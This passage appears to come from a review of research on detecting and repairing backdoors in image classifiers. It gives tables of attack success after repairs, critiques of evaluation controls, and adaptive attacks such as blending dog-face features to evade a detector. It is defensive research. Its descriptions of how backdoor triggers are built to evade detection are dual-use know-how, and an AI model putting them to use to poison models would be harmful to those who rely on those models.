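| ResNet-18 | 76.3 | 72.3 | 0.5 |
| VGG-19 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 0.2 |
| DenseNet | 89.6 | 87.7 | 8.7 |
| Vision transformer | 52.0 | 38.0 | 0.0 |

The other repairs could also bring attack success close to zero, but they lowered clean accuracy by 18 to 76 points. A defender who doesn't know the target class could try to repair all ten classes at once. This lowered clean accuracy by 22 points on the ResNet-18 and by 13 points on the VGG-19, where the attack success rate remained at 100%.

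Arazzi and Nocera propose repairing the shortlisted classes one at a time and keeping the repair that stops the attack. The shortlist included the true target on three of the four networks. On the ResNet-18, repairing the true target reduced attack success by 54 points, while repairing each of the other three classes had no effect.

Measuring attack success requires the real trigger, which Arazzi and Nocera assume the defender does not have. They also used attack success to choose which version of each repaired network to keep. Their results therefore show that the adapter can remove the backdoor, but a real defender might not be able to tell which class to repair or when the repair had worked.

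### Other triggers after a repair

Even a defender who has the trigger may stop repairing the network before the backdoor is gone. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tests whether other patterns still work after a repair has disabled the original trigger. The method first measures how the original trigger shifts image features on average. For each new image, it then computes a perturbation that pushes the network's prediction towards the target class and moves the features in the same direction as the trigger did.

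The tests used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and four dirty-label attacks. They compared two repairs, neural attention distillation and BAN, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons. The table gives attack success rates in per cent after each repair.

| Attack | BAN, original trigger | BAN, computed patterns | Distillation, original trigger | Distillation, computed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
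| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blended picture | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-Aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

These high rates do not establish that the backdoor survived. Computed perturbations can fool ordinary networks, so the same method might also succeed on a network that never had a backdoor. The paper tests clean networks only with the original triggers, which worked at about the rate expected by chance. A fair control would compute new patterns for a clean network under the same perturbation bound.

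In another test, the network was trained to classify images with the computed patterns correctly. Newly computed patterns still succeeded more than 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 for three of the four attacks. The paper attributes this to a backdoor that many triggers can still activate. One would also expect this result if the patterns were ordinary adversarial examples, because brief training of this kind rarely protects a network against new ones.

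The computed patterns differ from image to image, so an attacker would need access to the network and a new calculation for each picture. A sticker or a fixed corner patch requires neither. Turner and colleagues' attack was not among the four, but they had found that a backdoor trained with a faint trigger often works far better with a strong one. A repair that stops the faint trigger may therefore not stop the strong one, which is a simpler reason to test more than one trigger.

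### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the defence being tested. Yang, Miller and Kesidis also tried to defeat their own detector. CSO avoids the target class's features, so they made a trigger out of those features by blending parts of a dog's face into images of other classes and labelling the images "dog". MM-BD with CSO still identified all of these backdoors when the face was faint and 90% when it was strong. It identified only 40% of backdoors from an existing attack that trains the network to give clean and triggered images similar features. Both attacks use false labels, so these results don't show how well the detector would do against a clean-label attacker who adapted to it.

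Arazzi and Nocera gave their attacker control of the whole training process and full knowledge of the detector, but no knowledge of the repair. The attacker trained the network so that the target class would look normal to the adapters. Triggers that escaped detection tended to spread over the whole image, and fine-tuning on clean images could usually remove them. With one full-image trigger, however, the success rate kept swinging between 0% and 100% during the repair, so a defender without the trigger could not have known when to stop.
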